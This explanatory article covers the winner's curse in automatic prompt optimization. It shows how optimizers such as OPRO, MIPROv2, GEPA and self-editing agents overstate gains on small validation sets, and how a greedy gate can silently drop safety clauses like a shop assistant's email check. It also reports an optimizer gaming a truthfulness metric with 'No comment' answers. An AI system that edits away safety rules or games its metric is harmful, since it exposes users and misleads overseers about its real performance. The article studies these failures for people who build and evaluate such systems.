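# Winner's curse in automatic prompt optimization and the loss of safety clauses

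## How prompt optimizers choose a prompt, and where safety clauses stand

In automatic prompt optimization, software writes and chooses the instructions that a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) follows in an application. The software tries many wordings, scores each on a small set of example tasks and keeps the one with the highest score. Each score depends partly on luck, so the highest of many tends to overestimate how well its prompt works, an error statisticians call the winner's curse. This matters for safety because the winning prompt may happen to lack an instruction that prevented harm, and the lucky gain then looks like a benefit of deleting that instruction.

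### System prompts and safety clauses

A system prompt is the text that a developer places ahead of every conversation between a model and its users. It describes the job, the tools the model may use and the limits on their use. An online shop, for example, could run its customer-service assistant on these three sentences:

> You answer customers of an online shop. Look up the order, tell the customer where it is, and issue a refund if the returns policy allows one. Before you issue a refund, ask for the email address on the order, and stop if it does not match.

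The last sentence is a safety clause, which is a sentence or rule included in a prompt to prevent harm. Without it, a stranger who found an order number could collect someone else's money. The rest of the prompt is the task part.

Other safety clauses tell a model to refuse certain requests, or to ask before it deletes something. Prompts often contain several that overlap. In the main experiment of *Masked Erosion* (So, Liu and Long, 2026), an agent (a model that acts through software tools over many steps) keeps notes with login details for several apps, and some of those details belong to another user. Its prompt has four rules against misusing these details: one names the owner of each note, one allows a credential only if it matches the requester's own, one requires a check of the account after login, and one forbids acting with anybody else's credentials.

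### Propose, score, keep

Prompt optimizers differ in detail but follow the same basic loop. A proposer, usually a language model, reads the current prompt (the incumbent) and writes one or more revised versions (the candidates). The optimizer then runs the target model with each candidate on a set of tasks. A metric, which is a scoring function supplied by the developer, assigns each output a number, often 1 for a solved task and 0 for a failed one, and the average of these numbers is the candidate's score. An acceptance gate, which is any rule that decides whether a candidate replaces the incumbent, then compares the scores. The simplest gate, greedy acceptance, keeps any candidate that scores higher than the incumbent. Stricter gates require stronger evidence of a gain.

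For the shop, the tasks could be 100 simulated chats, and the metric could give a point to each chat that ends within six messages with the right order status or the right refund. Suppose the proposer returns this candidate: "Help customers of an online shop quickly. Find the order, give its status, and refund it if the policy allows." The proposer dropped the email check while tightening the wording, although nobody had asked it to remove the check.

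Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, put the loop into symbols. Let r(c, x) be 1 if the model solves task x under prompt c, and 0 if it fails. The true quality of a prompt, f(c), is the average of r over all the tasks the prompt will ever meet, which nobody can observe. The optimizer has n tasks, x₁ to xₙ, and computes the measured gain of a candidate c′ over the incumbent c:

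D = (1/n) · Σ [r(c′, xᵢ) − r(c, xᵢ)]

With several candidates on the table, greedy acceptance takes the one with the largest D and installs it if D is above zero.

The n tasks in this formula are the validation set, whose scores determine which candidate is kept. Papers also call it the training set, selection set or Pareto set. Under any of these names, its scores are not independent measurements of the winner, because they helped to pick it. A held-out set contains tasks that were not used to propose or choose a prompt, so it can measure the chosen prompt afterwards. In most of their experiments, Hu and Tang select a prompt on 16 to 256 tasks and measure it on 600 others.

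### The selection rules of the main optimizers

The pattern goes back to Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), which Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues introduced in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022). APE gives a language model a few example inputs and outputs and has it infer the instruction that connects them, by default 50 times. It scores all these candidates on a small random subset of the training examples, discards the weak ones, and repeats this with further examples until a handful remain. It then scores those on the whole training set and returns the one with the highest score, without comparing it to an existing prompt. In a run on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions designed to elicit false answers from models, Zhou and colleagues generated 200 candidates and used 100 questions to select among them.

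*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes OPRO, the other early method. The proposer receives the 20 best instructions so far with their scores, in ascending order, plus three example tasks, and writes eight new instructions. The optimizer scores these, updates the list and repeats, by default for 200 steps, which makes up to 1,600 candidates. On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems, it scores every candidate on the same 3.5% of the training problems, about 260 of them. For each task in Big-Bench Hard, a reasoning benchmark, it uses at most 50 problems. Yang and colleagues call these problems a training set and by default use no separate set to choose among the candidates, because in trials with a validation set, validation accuracy rose and fell together with training accuracy. The same scores therefore rank the candidates and influence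 what the proposer writes next.

MIPROv2 is an optimizer in DSPy, an open-source library for building and tuning programs made of language-model calls. It is based on the MIPRO algorithm from *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024). MIPRO first generates a fixed pool of instructions and worked examples, with 10 to 70 of each per step of the program in the published experiments. It then uses Bayesian optimization to search for the best combination. A statistical model predicts which combinations will score well, the optimizer tries one on a random minibatch of tasks, and the result updates the model. At regular intervals, MIPRO runs a full evaluation of the combination with the best average so far, and at the end it returns the highest scorer among those fully evaluated. DSPy currently defaults to minibatches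 of 35 tasks and a full evaluation every five search steps. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues used 500 examples to select prompts for most tasks, and 75 and 120 for two small datasets.

GEPA (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) is the current tool in this line. It is built around reflection, in which the proposer reads a transcript of what the model did on a few tasks, together with written feedback such as a compiler error or a list of missing documents, rather than just a score. One round goes as follows.

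1. GEPA picks a parent from its pool of prompts. Only prompts that hold the best score on at least one validation task are eligible, and those that lead on more tasks have a higher chance.
2. It runs the parent on a minibatch of three training tasks, and the proposer rewrites the prompt in the light of the transcripts and the feedback.
3. It runs the rewrite on the same three tasks. If the average has not improved, the rewrite goes no further.
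4. A rewrite that passes joins the pool, and GEPA scores it on the whole validation set.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average score on the validation set, which held 45 problems for competition mathematics and 300 for the question-answering tasks. GEPA's standing instructions tell the proposer to write down facts about the task and any strategy that worked, but they include nothing about keeping the rules already in the prompt.

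Some agents run a similar loop on themselves. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) defines a self-evolving agent as one that modifies its own parameters, context, tools or architecture based on its experience, with the explicit aim of performing better in future. Context includes the prompt and the agent's memory. The survey formalizes the objective as a utility function that assigns a single number to the agent's performance on each task. The loops that So and colleagues study fit this description. A proposer edits the prompts and tool rules around a fixed model, and a gate runs the old and new versions once each on a fresh batch of tasks, usually 40. Their greedy gate accepts the new version if it solves more of the tasks. OPRO and GEPA, by contrast, reuse the same tasks throughout a run.

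### What a task metric leaves out

All these rules maximize whatever number the metric returns. The developer must supply the metric (in DSPy, it is a required argument of GEPA), and it usually measures task success, such as whether the system gave the right answer, found the right document or issued the refund.

Under such a metric, the shop's safety clause can lose points but can hardly earn any. Nearly all the simulated customers are who they say they are, so checking their email addresses prevents no harm, and the extra message occasionally pushes a chat past the limit of six, which scores 0. The check helps only when the customer is an impostor, and a validation set of ordinary chats may contain none. Adding a few impostors does not help by itself, because a metric based only on whether the assistant paid an eligible refund awards the point when the prompt leads the assistant to pay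 the impostor. A clause may earn points by accidentally helping with the task, e.g. because the email address makes the order easier to find, but it still earns none for the harm it prevents.

Published experiments support this by showing the opposite case, in which rules do well when the metric measures what they are for. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues added arbitrary format rules to a trivia task, such as requiring lowercase for answers that name a person, and used a metric that checks them. It was the only task on which optimizing the instructions alone beat optimizing the worked examples alone. A safety clause is also a conditional rule, but its condition rarely comes true in the validation set, and the metric does not check whether the model follows it.

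PUPA, one of the GEPA benchmarks, comes closer to measuring safety. A trusted model rewrites a user's request before a more powerful but untrusted model receives it, and the score combines the quality of the answer with the amount of personal information leaked. With GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA raised this score on fresh tasks from 78.6 to 94.5, and its prompts gained more detailed privacy instructions during optimization. A metric that measured only answer quality would not have rewarded GEPA for adding those instructions.

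Optimizing a metric can also make a model too cautious. When Zhou and colleagues had APE maximize only truthfulness on TruthfulQA, it found instructions that led the model to answer "No comment", which is never false but rarely useful. In both cases, the optimizer chose prompts by their score, regardless of how cautious they made the model.

### Noise in a score

A score from n tasks is an estimate, and the standard error expresses its typical distance from the truth. If a prompt solves a share p of all possible tasks, the standard error of its measured accuracy on n randomly chosen tasks is

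√(p(1 − p)/n)

For p = 0.8 and n = 100, this gives 4 percentage points, so about two in three scores fall between 76% and 84%. Quadrupling the number of tasks halves the error. The table applies the formula to the validation sets above, assuming 80% accuracy for all of them to allow comparison.

| Experiment | Tasks that decide | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| APE on TruthfulQA | 100 | 4.0 |
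| OPRO on GSM8K | about 260 | 2.5 |
| OPRO on Big-Bench Hard | up to 50 | 5.7 or more |
| MIPRO, most tasks | 500 | 1.8 |
| MIPRO, smallest dataset | 75 | 4.6 |
| GEPA, competition mathematics | 45 | 6.0 |
| GEPA, question answering | 300 | 2.3 |
| Self-editing agents of So and colleagues | 40 | 6.3 |

Larger validation sets cost more money because scoring each task takes at least one model call, and often many. GEPA already spends most of its budget on validation, and Agrawal and colleagues suggest using smaller validation sets to make it more efficient. That would save calls but make the choice of prompt noisier.

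An optimizer compares prompts, so what counts is the error of a difference. If the candidate and the incumbent each faced their own random tasks, one might draw the easier ones, and the two errors would add up: at 80% accuracy and 100 tasks each, the standard error of the difference is 5.7 points. Scoring both prompts on the same tasks removes most of this. A task that both solve, or that both fail, contributes zero to D. Only the discordant items contribute, i.e. the tasks that one of the two prompts solves and the other fails. If q is the share of discordant items and Δ the true gain, the standard error of D is

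√((q − Δ²)/n)

which is small when the two prompts mostly agree.

The two prompts agree less often than one might expect. In Hu and Tang's runs, q − Δ² was between about 0.03 and 0.2, although the candidates were all rewrites of one instruction. The standard error of a measured gain is therefore 4 to 11 points with 16 tasks and 1 to 3 points with 256. Models are sensitive to wording even when the meaning barely changes. Yang and colleagues found that one model solved 71.8% of the GSM8K test problems with "Let's think step by step", 60.5% with "Let's solve the problem together", and 49.4% with a sentence that merged the two. Many models also sample their answers at random, so the same prompt can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next, and some discordant items therefore have nothing to do with the edit.

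In the shop example, suppose the incumbent solves 80 of the 100 simulated chats and the candidate without the email check solves 83. Both solve 75 and both fail 12. Of the 13 discordant chats, the candidate wins eight and the incumbent five. The measured gain is 3 points, with a standard error of 3.6. If a fair coin had decided each of the 13, the candidate would have won eight or more 29% of the time. Greedy acceptance requires only a positive gain, so the candidate becomes the new incumbent and the assistant stops asking for the email address.

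## Why the best of many noisy scores is too high

The round in the shop example had only one rewrite. When the best of several rewrites is chosen, there are more chances for one to score high by luck. Under simple assumptions, the number of candidates and the noise in their scores determine the size of the resulting error.

### Candidates of equal quality

Suppose first that all the candidates are equally good, so only luck separates their scores. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006), a paper on decision analysis, gives an example with two options of equal value. Each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same fixed amount. If the errors are independent, the higher estimate is too high 75% of the time and too low only when both are, the other 25%. So although each estimate is right on average, the chosen one exceeds the truth by an average of half the fixed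 amount.

With K candidates the reasoning is the same. The error in an accuracy score from a few dozen tasks or more roughly follows a normal distribution. The highest of K independent scores lies below a value v only if all K scores do, so if F(v) is the probability for one score, the probability for the highest is F(v) to the power K. This moves the whole distribution upwards. If every candidate has the same true quality and its score has a standard error e, the expected highest score is

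true quality + κ_K · e

where κ_K (kappa) is the expected maximum of K independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The last column of the table assumes a standard error of 4 points, as for 100 tasks at 80% accuracy.

| Candidates (K) | κ_K | Expected excess of the highest score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 6.2 |
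| 16 | 1.77 | 7.1 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 10.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 13.0 |

The excess grows quickly over the first few candidates, then slowly. Going from 16 candidates to 1,000 multiplies it by 1.8, while cutting the validation set from 100 tasks to 25 doubles it.

### Candidates that truly differ

Real rewrites are not all equally good, and one might hope that the best score then usually belongs to the best prompt and is therefore accurate. Smith and Winkler proved that the bias remains. Their theorem requires only that each estimate is unbiased, i.e. that it would equal the true value on average if one repeated the measurement many times. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Write v for a true value and V for its estimate, let w be the option with the highest estimate, and let b be the option that is truly best. Then

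V_w − v_w ≥ V_w − v_b ≥ V_b − v_b

The first inequality holds because no true value exceeds v_b, and the second because no estimate exceeds V_w. The right-hand side is the error of option b, which is the same option no matter which one wins, so it averages zero. The left-hand side is the winner's error, so its average cannot be negative. That average is zero only if the winner is always a truly best option. Smith and Winkler named this bias the optimizer's curse. The older name, winner's curse, comes from auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who overestimated the prize most.

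The bias shrinks as the options' true values move apart. With three equally good options, the winner's estimate is too high by 0.85 standard errors on average. If the true values are one standard error apart, the best option wins 73% of the time and the average bias is 0.54. At two standard errors apart the bias is 0.21, and at three it is 0.07. These values come from Smith and Winkler (2007), *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse*. The original paper had a simulation error and gave the bias as 0.22 for true values one standard error apart, a figure that Ben-Haim's notes still reproduce.

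The candidate with the highest score is still the best guess at which one is best, provided all the scores are equally precise and nothing else is known about the candidates. But it is a mistake to treat that score as a forecast of how well the candidate will do.

Harrison and March (1984) studied the gap between the expected and actual results of a decision, which they called postdecision surprise. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, examined the problem in machine learning, where developers use validation scores to choose a learning algorithm's settings. They argued that low variance in these scores matters at least as much as lack of bias. In one experiment, they generated 1,000 artificial datasets of 64 examples and tuned a classifier on each, step by step, to reduce its estimated error. The estimated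 error fell throughout, but the true error fell only for the first 30 to 40 steps and then began to rise, because the later steps fitted peculiarities of the 64 examples.

Cawley and Talbot also compared a simple classifier with a more flexible version that had a separate setting for every input variable. In principle, the flexible version could always do at least as well, since it includes the simple one as a special case. It had significantly lower test error on only one of 13 benchmark datasets, although its selection score was better on most. With more settings to adjust, the search was more likely to find a combination that scored well by chance, and the text of a prompt can vary in far more ways than a few dozen numerical settings.

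The theorem covers only scores that are correct on average. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examines policies whose benefits researchers had predicted with a statistical model instead of measuring them. If the model is biased, a search for the best policy finds the cases that the model overestimates, and a second model trained on separate data can overestimate them too. In a simulated refugee-placement problem, designed so that no policy could beat random assignment, the usual evaluation reported employment gains of around 60%. A prompt optimizer runs each prompt instead of predicting its results, so its scores are unbiased estimates of whatever the metric measures. But if the shop's metric awards a point for paying an impostor, it will also do so on fresh tasks, and correcting for luck will not fix that error.

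### A model of one round

The scores in a prompt optimizer are not independent, because all the candidates face the same tasks and the same incumbent. Hu and Tang adapt the classical result to this case. They write the measured gain of candidate k over the incumbent as

D_k = Δ_k + c + u_k

The true gain Δ_k varies between rewrites, with mean μ and standard deviation s. The error c is common to all candidates in a round. For example, if the incumbent happens to fail several validation tasks of a kind it usually solves, every candidate looks better by the same amount. The error u_k, with standard deviation e, is specific to candidate k and arises because the candidates solve different tasks, some of which happen to be in the validation set. Hu and Tang assume that all these quantities are independent and normally distributed.

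Their Proposition 1 gives the expected overstatement for the candidate w with the largest measured gain:

average of (D_w − Δ_w) = κ_K · e² / √(s² + e²) + average of c

The formula follows in two steps. Within a round, the measured gains have a standard deviation of √(s² + e²), so the winner's lead over the average candidate is κ_K times that. On average, a share s²/(s² + e²) of the lead is real and the rest is luck. An optimizer can estimate this share and shrink the lead accordingly. The shared error moves all the candidates up or down together, so it cannot affect which one wins. On fresh tasks, meaning tasks not used in earlier choices, it averages zero and drops out of the formula.

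With 16 candidates and a private error of 4 points, the formula gives the winner a lead of 7.1 points over the average candidate if the rewrites are equally good (s = 0), and all of that lead is luck. If their true quality varies with a standard deviation of 4 points, the lead is 10 points, of which 5 are luck. With a standard deviation of 8 points, the lead is 15.8 points, of which 3.2 are luck. The bias is therefore largest when the proposer's rewrites hardly differ in quality, which is also when choosing between them helps least.

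The private error depends on how often the candidates disagree. If two equally accurate candidates get different results on a share d of the tasks, the difference between their scores has variance d/n, and each of them contributes half of it:

e = √(d/(2n))

Scoring the prompts on the same tasks reduces the bias, just as it reduces the error of a single comparison, because chance differences in which tasks were drawn largely cancel. The bias is smaller still when the rewrites are similar, because they solve mostly the same tasks and d is small. In the two-option example, if the errors were perfectly correlated, both estimates would be too high half of the time and too low the other half, so picking the higher one would cause no bias.

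### An example with 16 rewrites and 50 tasks

Suppose an optimizer starts from a seed prompt, writes 16 rewrites and scores all 17 prompts on the same 50 tasks. Each prompt would solve 70% of all the tasks it could be given, so no rewrite is better or worse than the seed. Any two prompts would get different results on 16% of these tasks, with each solving 8% that the other fails. Both would solve 62% and both would fail 22%.

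The private error is √(0.16/100), or 4.0 points. The true gains are all zero, so the winner's expected apparent gain over the seed is 1.77 × 4.0, about 7.1 points. On average, the seed solves 35 of the 50 tasks and the top-scoring rewrite solves 38 or 39. A developer who saw these numbers would probably attribute the difference to the new wording.

The optimizer also replaces the seed and shows an apparent gain in about nine runs out of ten, even though all 17 prompts are equally good. Without ties, each prompt would be equally likely to score highest, so the seed would be kept in about one run in 17. Ties make this slightly more common because greedy acceptance replaces the seed only when another prompt scores strictly higher.

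If each prompt had been scored on its own random 50 tasks, the scores would have been independent, each with a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/50), or 6.5 points. The winner's score would then have been about 11.5 points above its true accuracy, so scoring every prompt on the same tasks removes 4.4 points of bias. If the rewrites were near-copies that disagreed on only 4% of tasks, the apparent gain would fall to 3.5 points. Using 200 tasks with the disagreement still at 16% would also reduce it to 3.5 points.

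The example is simpler than a real run, in which rewrites differ in quality and some resemble each other more than others do. But its balance of errors is realistic. The shared and private errors each account for half the variance of a measured gain in the example, and the private error accounted for 44% to 60% in Hu and Tang's runs.

### How acceptance raises the bias

Proposition 1 describes the best-scoring candidate before the acceptance gate is applied. Winners that pass greedy acceptance are luckier on average than those that fail. The shared error now matters too, because a round is more likely to end in a replacement when the incumbent does badly by chance. In the 16-rewrite example, the gate rejects so few winners that the expected overstatement of an accepted rewrite is just under 8 points, compared with 7.1 before the gate.

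The effect is much larger when most rewrites are harmful, as they were after the first round in Hu and Tang's experiments. They give the case of a single candidate whose true loss relative to the incumbent equals the standard error of its measured gain, about 5.7 points with 50 tasks and 16% disagreement. This candidate still shows a positive gain 16% of the time. When it does, the measured gain averages about 3 points, which overstates the true effect by 8.6 points, or 1.53 standard errors. The overstatement comes entirely from the gate, which accepts this candidate only when its score is high by luck, so an optimizer that tests one edit at a time has the same problem.

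Over many rounds, these errors can add up to a real decline. Hu and Tang consider an optimizer that draws fresh tasks every round while its proposer keeps writing equally harmful rewrites. Each accepted rewrite then lowers the true quality but is recorded as a gain. This happens more often when the optimizer tries more rewrites per round and less often when it uses more tasks. If all 16 rewrites in the example were 2 points worse than the incumbent, a greedy optimizer would still accept one in more than four rounds out of five. True accuracy would fall by about 1.7 points per round, or 17 points over ten rounds, while the log would show a series of improvements.

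### What changes when the tasks stay the same

When an optimizer keeps one validation set for the whole run, as OPRO and GEPA do, the calculation changes from the second round onwards.

After the first round of the example, the incumbent is a prompt with an expected score of 77.1% and a true accuracy of 70%. Hu and Tang call the difference its inflation. The optimizer scores the next 16 rewrites on the same 50 tasks and compares them with this inflated score. This subtracts the incumbent's lucky error from every measured gain, so the shared error c no longer averages zero. If the new rewrites do not share the incumbent's luck, c averages −7.1 points, which cancels the expected advantage of the best of the 16. The incumbent's inflation still grows, but slowly. After ten rounds, the incumbent is in effect the best of 160 equally good prompts, and its expected inflation is about 10.7 points,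 far less than ten times 7.1.

That calculation depends on how much luck carries over from one prompt to the next. A rewrite usually keeps much of the incumbent's wording. If a phrase happens to suit these 50 tasks and no others, later prompts that keep it also start from an inflated score and can add to it. A proposer that reads the failures on the validation tasks can also write instructions that fit those tasks in particular. The model assumes fresh tasks and does not predict the net effect.

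An incumbent with an inflated score may also keep out better prompts. Suppose a later rewrite truly solves 75% of tasks, 5 points more than the incumbent. Its expected score is still about 2 points below the incumbent's score of 77.1%, so with a private error of 4 points, it wins the comparison only about 30% of the time. If both prompts were scored on fresh tasks, it would win about 81% of the time. Hu and Tang call this possible mechanism lock-in. It makes greedy acceptance more cautious, which helps when most rewrites are harmful, but it can also preserve a prompt that won by luck. If that prompt is the shop prompt without the email check, a later rewrite that restores the check also has to beat the inflated score.

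The evidence for lock-in is indirect. With 16 validation tasks, rewrites that replaced an already selected incumbent overstated their gains by an average of 5.2 points, compared with 9.7 in the model for fresh tasks. A higher bar for replacing the incumbent would produce this pattern, but Hu and Tang did not isolate the cause.

They also looked for good rewrites that the gate had missed. The share of candidates with a positive measured gain fell from 61% in the first round to 1.7% in rounds 11 to 20. The share with a positive gain on held-out tasks fell much less, from 50% to 16%. Most of these late held-out gains were below 1.8 points, about one standard error of the held-out measurement, and may not have been gains at all, so the smaller drop is weak evidence that the optimizer was rejecting many real improvements. The share with held-out gains of at least 1.8 points fell from 32% to 2.3%,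 nearly as steeply as the measured share.

In one setting, which involved sorting questions by the type of answer they call for, Hu and Tang compared drawing 64 new tasks for every round with reusing the same tasks, with three runs under each condition. The runs with fresh tasks accepted 33 rewrites, 39% of them harmful, while those with reused tasks accepted 16, 25% of them harmful. The final gain on held-out tasks was 14.4 points with fresh tasks and 21.3 with reused ones. Accepting fewer rewrites seems to have helped here, but the difference in harmful shares could easily be chance, and the runs with fresh tasks also had fewer usable rewrites to choose from in each round.

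## How large the overstatement is in real optimizers

Hu and Tang's formula depends on how much the rewrites differ in quality, which an optimizer can only estimate. A more direct way to measure the overstatement is to run an optimizer and rescore its prompts on tasks it never used. Hu and Tang did this with their own optimization loop, and then with GEPA and MIPROv2.

### A model that rewrites its own instruction

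In the main experiments, a small open model, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, both solved the tasks and rewrote the instructions. The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types by the answer they call for (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 kinds of request (Banking77), and solving mathematics problems (GSM8K). Every run began with a one-sentence instruction such as "Classify the question." In each of 20 rounds, the model read the current instruction, a description of the task and four of its own mistakes, then wrote four rewrites. Greedy acceptance then chose among them on the same validation set in every round.

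An exploratory study had only three runs per condition. It also took the four mistakes from the validation set, which was a flaw because a larger set then gave the model more varied examples to learn from. Hu and Tang therefore wrote down their hypotheses and tests in advance and ran a second study with eight runs per condition, 600 new held-out tasks and a separate pool of mistakes, so that the size of the validation set affected only the measurement. They finished the analysis script ten minutes after the launch, when 16 of the 336 runs were complete, which they disclose as a departure from the plan. The table shows the results under greedy acceptance, in percentage points. The real gain is the improvement over the starting instruction on held-out tasks, and the excess is the final validation score minus the final held-out accuracy.

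| Model and task | Real gain, 16 validation tasks | Excess, 16 tasks | Real gain, 256 validation tasks | Excess, 256 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 17.3 | 24.2 | 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 16.6 | 20.4 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 19.6 | 3.1 | 4.9 |

The final score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 validation tasks, 5 to 12 with 64, and 1 to 5 with 256. The drop in overstatement between 16 and 256 tasks was statistically significant in every setting except Banking77 (p = 0.058).

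The excess differs slightly from the overstatement of the gain, because the starting instruction may also score too high or too low on a small validation set. After subtracting that initial error, Hu and Tang found an average overstatement in rounds 11 to 20 of 13.6 points with 16 tasks, 7.2 with 64 and 1.7 with 256. Banking77 is the clearest case of a false gain, since validation scores with 16 tasks rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell slightly.

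In some runs, Hu and Tang scored every candidate, including candidates the gate rejected, on the held-out tasks. On TREC, 75 to 100% of the first rewrites beat the one-sentence instruction, which left a lot of room for improvement. After the first round, only 4 to 39% of rewrites improved on the incumbent, depending on the model and the task, and rewrites lowered the score by 0.2 to 13.5 points on average. A 14-billion-parameter proposer barely helped, with 9 to 20% of its later rewrites being improvements.

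Across the four settings, the greedy gate accepted 69 rewrites when it used 16 tasks, and 19 of them lowered held-out accuracy. When it used 256 tasks, it accepted 150, and 49 of them lowered held-out accuracy. The larger set mainly prevented the bigger mistakes, since the share of accepted rewrites that lowered held-out accuracy by at least 1.8 points fell from 19% to 11%. None of the instructions contained a safety clause, but the gate would have accepted a rewrite that dropped one if the evidence had been the same.

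These runs also test the formula, which applies only to rewrites accepted in the first round, when the validation tasks are still fresh. Hu and Tang estimated the spread in quality from separate pilot runs and allowed for the effect of the gate. The formula predicted average overstatements of 9.0, 3.8 and 1.3 points for 16, 64 and 256 tasks, and the observed averages were 9.1, 3.2 and 0.1. Individual settings fit less well. With 16 tasks, the 1.5B model's first gain was overstated by an average of 1.9 points on TREC, where the formula predicted 5.9, and 12.9 points on Banking77, where it predicted 7.0, though each of these observed averages covers only four to six accepted rewrites.

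### GEPA and MIPROv2

Hu and Tang also tested two more elaborate optimizers, GEPA and MIPROv2, with newer models. Qwen3.5-4B performed the tasks and the larger Qwen3.8-27B proposed prompts, with five runs per condition. The experiments measure how much GEPA's validation scores overstate performance. GEPA uses these scores to choose a prompt, and a developer sees them when the run ends. The experiments do not call the original GEPA paper's published gains into question, because that paper measures its improvements on separate test sets.

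| Optimizer and starting prompt | Task | Measured gain, 16 validation tasks | Real gain | Measured gain, 256 validation tasks | Real gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, one sentence | TREC | 45.0 | 18.5 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| GEPA, one sentence | Banking77 | 22.5 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| GEPA, its own best prompt | TREC | 25.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| GEPA, its own best prompt | Banking77 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
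| MIPROv2, one sentence | TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, one sentence | Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

The restarts most closely resemble the situation of a developer who re-optimizes a prompt that already works. Hu and Tang restarted from the prompts that GEPA had returned after a long run with 256 validation tasks. These prompts were 755 words long for TREC and 2,151 for Banking77. With 16 validation tasks, the measured gain was 25.0 points on both datasets, or four more tasks solved out of 16. The real gains were 1.6 points on TREC and 4.1 on Banking77.

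Hu and Tang's own loop showed a similar overstatement when Qwen3.5-4B started from a competent instruction. With 16 tasks, its measured gains averaged 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, while held-out accuracy changed by −1.5 and +0.2 points. These averages cover eight runs. Hu and Tang added four of them after seeing the results of the first four, so they call the combined significance tests exploratory.

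Where GEPA's overstatement was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times what the formula predicts. The formula assumes that the prompts were generated independently of the validation set, but GEPA picks the parents of new prompts by their validation scores, so luck already influences which prompts exist. A small validation set also leaves more of the budget for search, so GEPA chooses among more candidates using noisier scores. Hu and Tang compared the runs that started from the one-sentence prompt after 2,250 metric calls, each of which scores one output on one task. By then GEPA had collected 91 prompts with 16 validation tasks and nine with 256.

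MIPROv2 gives a cleaner comparison because it chose from nearly the same 16 proposed instructions whether the validation set was small or large. On TREC, the larger set raised the real gain from 5.8 to 11.4 points and did better in all five pairs of runs. On Banking77, the prompts chosen with 16 tasks were slightly worse than the starting sentence, although their validation scores were 5 points higher.

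### Large pools of similar prompts

The simplest optimizer writes many prompts, scores each one once and returns the best. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (2026) measures the bias of this method on three text-classification tasks with two small models. The experiments repeatedly draw validation sets of 20 to 200 examples from a record of which prompts classify which examples correctly, to measure how far the winner's score typically exceeds its true accuracy. The bias grew with the number of candidates and shrank roughly with the square root of the number of examples. It reached 8.8 points with 100 candidates and 100 examples on Subj, the task of telling subjective sentences from objective ones. A live run of another optimizer, based on a genetic algorithm, had a bias within the predicted range on all three tasks.

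The prompts were so similar that, by two different estimates, a pool of 105 to 111 candidates behaved like about 1.5 to 3.5 independent ones. APE-style prompts were the most alike. The effective number of independent prompts among them was only 2 to 4% of the actual number, compared with 14 to 24% for handwritten prompts and for paraphrases.

The preprint's results suggest, contrary to its abstract, that this similarity makes the bias smaller than it would be for independent candidates. A pool that behaves like three candidates offers fewer chances of a lucky score than 100 independent ones would. A correction designed for independent candidates also overshot badly in the preprint, which implies that the bias was smaller than in the independent case.

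Similar prompts share many of their errors, and shared errors do not affect which prompt wins. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) measured this effect with eight configurations of one model on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions. When all eight answered the same 64 questions, the winning score was on average 3.1 points above the true accuracy of the best configuration. When each answered a separate set of eight questions, the average gap was 18.9 points.

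Much of that difference comes from the smaller number of questions per configuration. For eight equally good configurations with the same errors, the excess would have been 5.2 points in the shared design and 24.1 in the separate one, a ratio of 4.7. Having eight questions instead of 64 accounts for a factor of about 2.8, and the loss of the shared errors accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.7. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) also found that winning scores were too high in tuning experiments on MMLU-Pro, sometimes by enough to change which system a developer would deploy.

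Choosing among 100 similar rewrites is still more harmful than choosing among two or three. A score from 100 tasks has a standard error of at most 5 points, so it would take at least 16 independent candidates of equal quality to produce an expected bias of 8.8 points. The preprint's effective number describes how similar the candidates are, but using it as K in the formula would greatly underestimate the bias.

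### Earlier and independent measurements

In experiments with OPRO, an early prompt optimizer, Yang and colleagues found that training accuracy was often 5 to 20 points higher than test accuracy. They argued that this does little harm as long as all instructions overfit to a similar extent, because the one with the highest training accuracy is then still the best. This argument covers what Hu and Tang call shared error, but not private error, which can change the ranking. Yang and colleagues suggested a larger training set and fewer search steps as possible remedies. Most of their optimized instructions still beat the handwritten ones on the test problems.

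In a small experiment at Google, an optimized prompt lost almost all of its training gain on test examples. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, optimized a prompt that classifies online comments as hate speech. The handwritten prompt, "Does this input contain hate speech?", had an error rate of 17.5% to 20% on the training examples. Optimizing for accuracy produced a much longer question that listed religion, ethnicity and other characteristics, and its training error was 8.7%. On test examples, the handwritten prompt had an error rate of 14.5% and the optimized prompt had one of 14.1%.

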